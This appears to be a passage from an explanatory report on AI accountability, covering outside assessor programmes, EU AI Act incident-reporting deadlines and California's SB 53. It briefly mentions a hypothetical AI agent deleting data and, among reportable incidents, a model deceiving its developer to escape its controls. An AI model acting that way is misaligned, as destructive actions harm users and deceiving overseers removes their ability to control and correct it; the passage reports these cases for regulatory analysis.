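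NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms the lack of standards, saying that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

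Both programmes are better than a company investigating itself in private. But they mainly assess models and safeguards, and an engineer accused of misusing an agent has no obvious way to ask the assessors to investigate.

### Incident-reporting duties

The law requires makers to report some AI failures, but probably few of the ordinary ones that lead to arguments about user error. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

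Article 73 of the Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The maker normally has 15 days, but only ten if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This makes part of the procedure's first step, preserving the evidence, a legal duty. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027.

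Requiring an investigation does not guarantee that it will be done well. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models called for "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do it or what information to use.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a user doesn't have to wait for the developer to do it.

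The hypothetical deletion would probably not have to be reported under either law, unless the lost data led to much worse harm. Yet small failures are often the best early evidence of a defect, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. The EU Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require a report if such a system helped a European army choose the wrong target.
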